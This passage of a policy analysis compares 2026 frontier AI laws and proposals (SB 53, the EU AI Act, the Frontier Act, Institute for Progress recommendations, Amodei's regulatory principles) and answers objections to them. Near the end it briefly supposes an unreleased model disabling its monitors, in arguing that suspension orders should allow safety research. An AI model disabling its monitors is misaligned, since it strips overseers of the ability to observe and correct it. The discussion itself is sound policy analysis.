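| SB 53 (in force) | Yes, mostly through confidential summaries | No right of access | No specific disclosure | $1 million |
| EU AI Act (in force) | Unclear before release | Commission and its experts | Training compute only | $1.5 billion |
| White House Accord (voluntary) | Yes, during training | Assessor chosen by the company | No specific disclosure | None |
| Frontier Act (proposed) | Yes | Annual audits and, for the largest, licensed verifiers | No specific disclosure | $90 million |

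A summary by Rep. Trahan's office describes the bill's daily fines, which account for the difference between $1 million and $90 million. State attorneys general could also enforce the bill if they opted in.

The Frontier Act would also block state laws on transparency, auditing and incident reporting, the main subjects of SB 53, RAISE and SB 315. Transformer reports that several analysts saw a timing problem, because the state rules would lapse before the federal ones were ready. Delaying the block until the federal system was working would fix this.

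The bill was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will expire and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report that more than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. But incoming leaders have not agreed whether to create a special AI committee, and Lau and colleagues think the states may move faster than Congress.

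A narrower bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require companies to maintain ways to shut down their advanced systems, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

### What the Institute for Progress recommends

The Institute for Progress's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues) goes further than these laws on disclosure about automated research. It recommends that companies publish how well AI can automate particular research tasks, how far each company has automated its own work, and how it manages the risks. It also recommends that they publish more about the science behind AI progress and the values they train models to follow.

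They want Congress to require companies to disclose how they manage the risks of automated research, report incidents, protect whistleblowers and provide the documents that set out how a model should behave. Reporting progress towards automation would remain voluntary. This spares companies from revealing their methods, but it lets them choose how to measure progress. Anthropic published the share of research that Claude leads, while OpenAI published the share of tasks agents finish alone, so nobody can use the two figures to tell which company is further along.

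Congress has one bill that would make automated research a direct trigger for reporting. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June 2026, would require reports about an internal model that, "when unprompted, has demonstrated the ability to materially accelerate or automate" AI research, as quoted by Fist and colleagues. The words "when unprompted" could exclude the agents that companies use now, since people tell those agents what to work on. A trigger based on how much research a model does, with or without a prompt, would be more useful.

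The institute's plan to move resources out of risky research also depends on governments being able to check whether a company has crossed a threshold for automation and whether it moved its compute afterwards. Governments can't check this if the company alone measures both, so Fist and colleagues recommend work on verification technology. They are not certain that deliberately slowing AI is worthwhile, so they favour measures that would be useful even if automated research never becomes dangerous. No current law requires companies to move resources as the plan describes.

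### Amodei's principles

Anthropic's proposals have become stricter over the past year. In 2025, the company backed transparency laws because it thought the risks were still too vague for detailed rules. In June, Amodei (2026) argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency laws were no longer enough. He compared AI models to aircraft and wanted the government to block or reverse the release of models that failed safety tests.

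In November, Anthropic's CEO extended his regulatory proposal to work inside companies. Companies would have to assess risks when they begin training a new frontier model and when they begin using it internally, as well as at release. Government bodies or accredited third parties would test and audit models, and officials could stop training or internal use if the risk was unacceptable (Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026)). Safety requirements would rise with a model's abilities. His other principles are embedded evaluators and a waiting period before a new model helps build its successor.

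Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed in most areas, whereas the Frontier Act would block much of what states have done. He would keep companies liable for harm caused by their carelessness even if they followed the rules.

Anthropic's June framework deals with the problem of lenient auditors better than the Frontier Act does. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that evaluators would be barred from having financial ties to the developer, and that a system for rating and assigning them would prevent companies from choosing lenient ones. The framework would also require evaluators to test for four risks, including automated research.

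Amodei published the November principles only on the last day of the month, and they are an outline rather than a bill. Some lawmakers consider them far too weak. Representative Greg Casar, who wants a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, responded that "blog posts are nice" but laws are better (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, 2026).

### Objections and replies

Critics suspect that the leading companies want rules that suit them. This suspicion has some basis, because Anthropic helped pass the laws in California, New York and Illinois and promised substantial money for its own proposals. Trump made nearly the opposite complaint, that the regulation these companies want would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy".

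Supporters reply that the rules exempt small companies. Anthropic's framework would apply only above 10²⁵ operations, and only to developers with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion a year in research spending. A well-funded new competitor could still be covered before it sold anything, because of its research spending.

Rules that discouraged open-weight models would damage safety research, because outside researchers rely on those models when they can't get access to closed ones. David Sacks, a technology investor and former White House AI adviser, accused the leading closed labs of wanting the government to "eliminate their open source competition". A law could protect outside researchers' work by exempting research on models that are already available.

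Another objection is that officials won't understand what they regulate. Amodei acknowledges that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions, and that a technology's effects may become clear only when it is hard to control. Staffing is also a problem, and the head of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation resigned in July after three months. California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the summaries on internal use, mainly prepares for disasters such as earthquakes and wildfires.

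Licensing private verifiers, the usual proposal, would only partly solve the shortage of experts. Verifiers can pay more and hire faster than a government, but they would recruit from the same small group as the companies, and the agency would still need people who could recognise a bad audit. Congress could start with reporting duties, which need fewer experts, and use the reports to work out what auditors should look for.

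Officials could misuse a power to stop research. They might hold back a company that had criticised the president, or demand changes to a model in return for approval. The White House has already decided which customers could use GPT-5.6 during its preview, with no statute setting the standards. The Frontier Act would limit misuse by allowing only the commerce secretary to use its suspension power, and only when there is an imminent catastrophic risk. The president could not use the power directly but can dismiss the secretary, which weakens this limit. A right to quick court review would be a better safeguard.

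A suspension order could also stop alignment research on the model that prompted it. If OpenAI discovered that an unreleased model was disabling its monitors, the company's researchers would need to run the model to find out why. The order should therefore allow safety work in a secure environment, with an outside evaluator to check that the work is for safety.

The most common objection to slowing AI development is that China could catch up. In July, the strong performance of a Chinese model, Kimi K3, suggested that the gap was closing. The publication Transformer replied that a shortage of chips still holds Chinese developers back. Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, told investors that he needed 200,000 of Huawei's latest chips to train a frontier model but could get only 16,000. He expected the shortage to last at least three years. Transformer concluded that tighter export controls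 could preserve the American lead, though they also give China a reason to build its own chip industry faster.

The objection applies mainly to waiting periods and suspensions. An audit or a quarterly report takes some staff time but doesn't stop a training run. Fist and colleagues add that leading companies in both countries probably already know most of the general technical measures that their proposal would make public. Under the proposal, companies could give details of new breakthroughs to the government alone.
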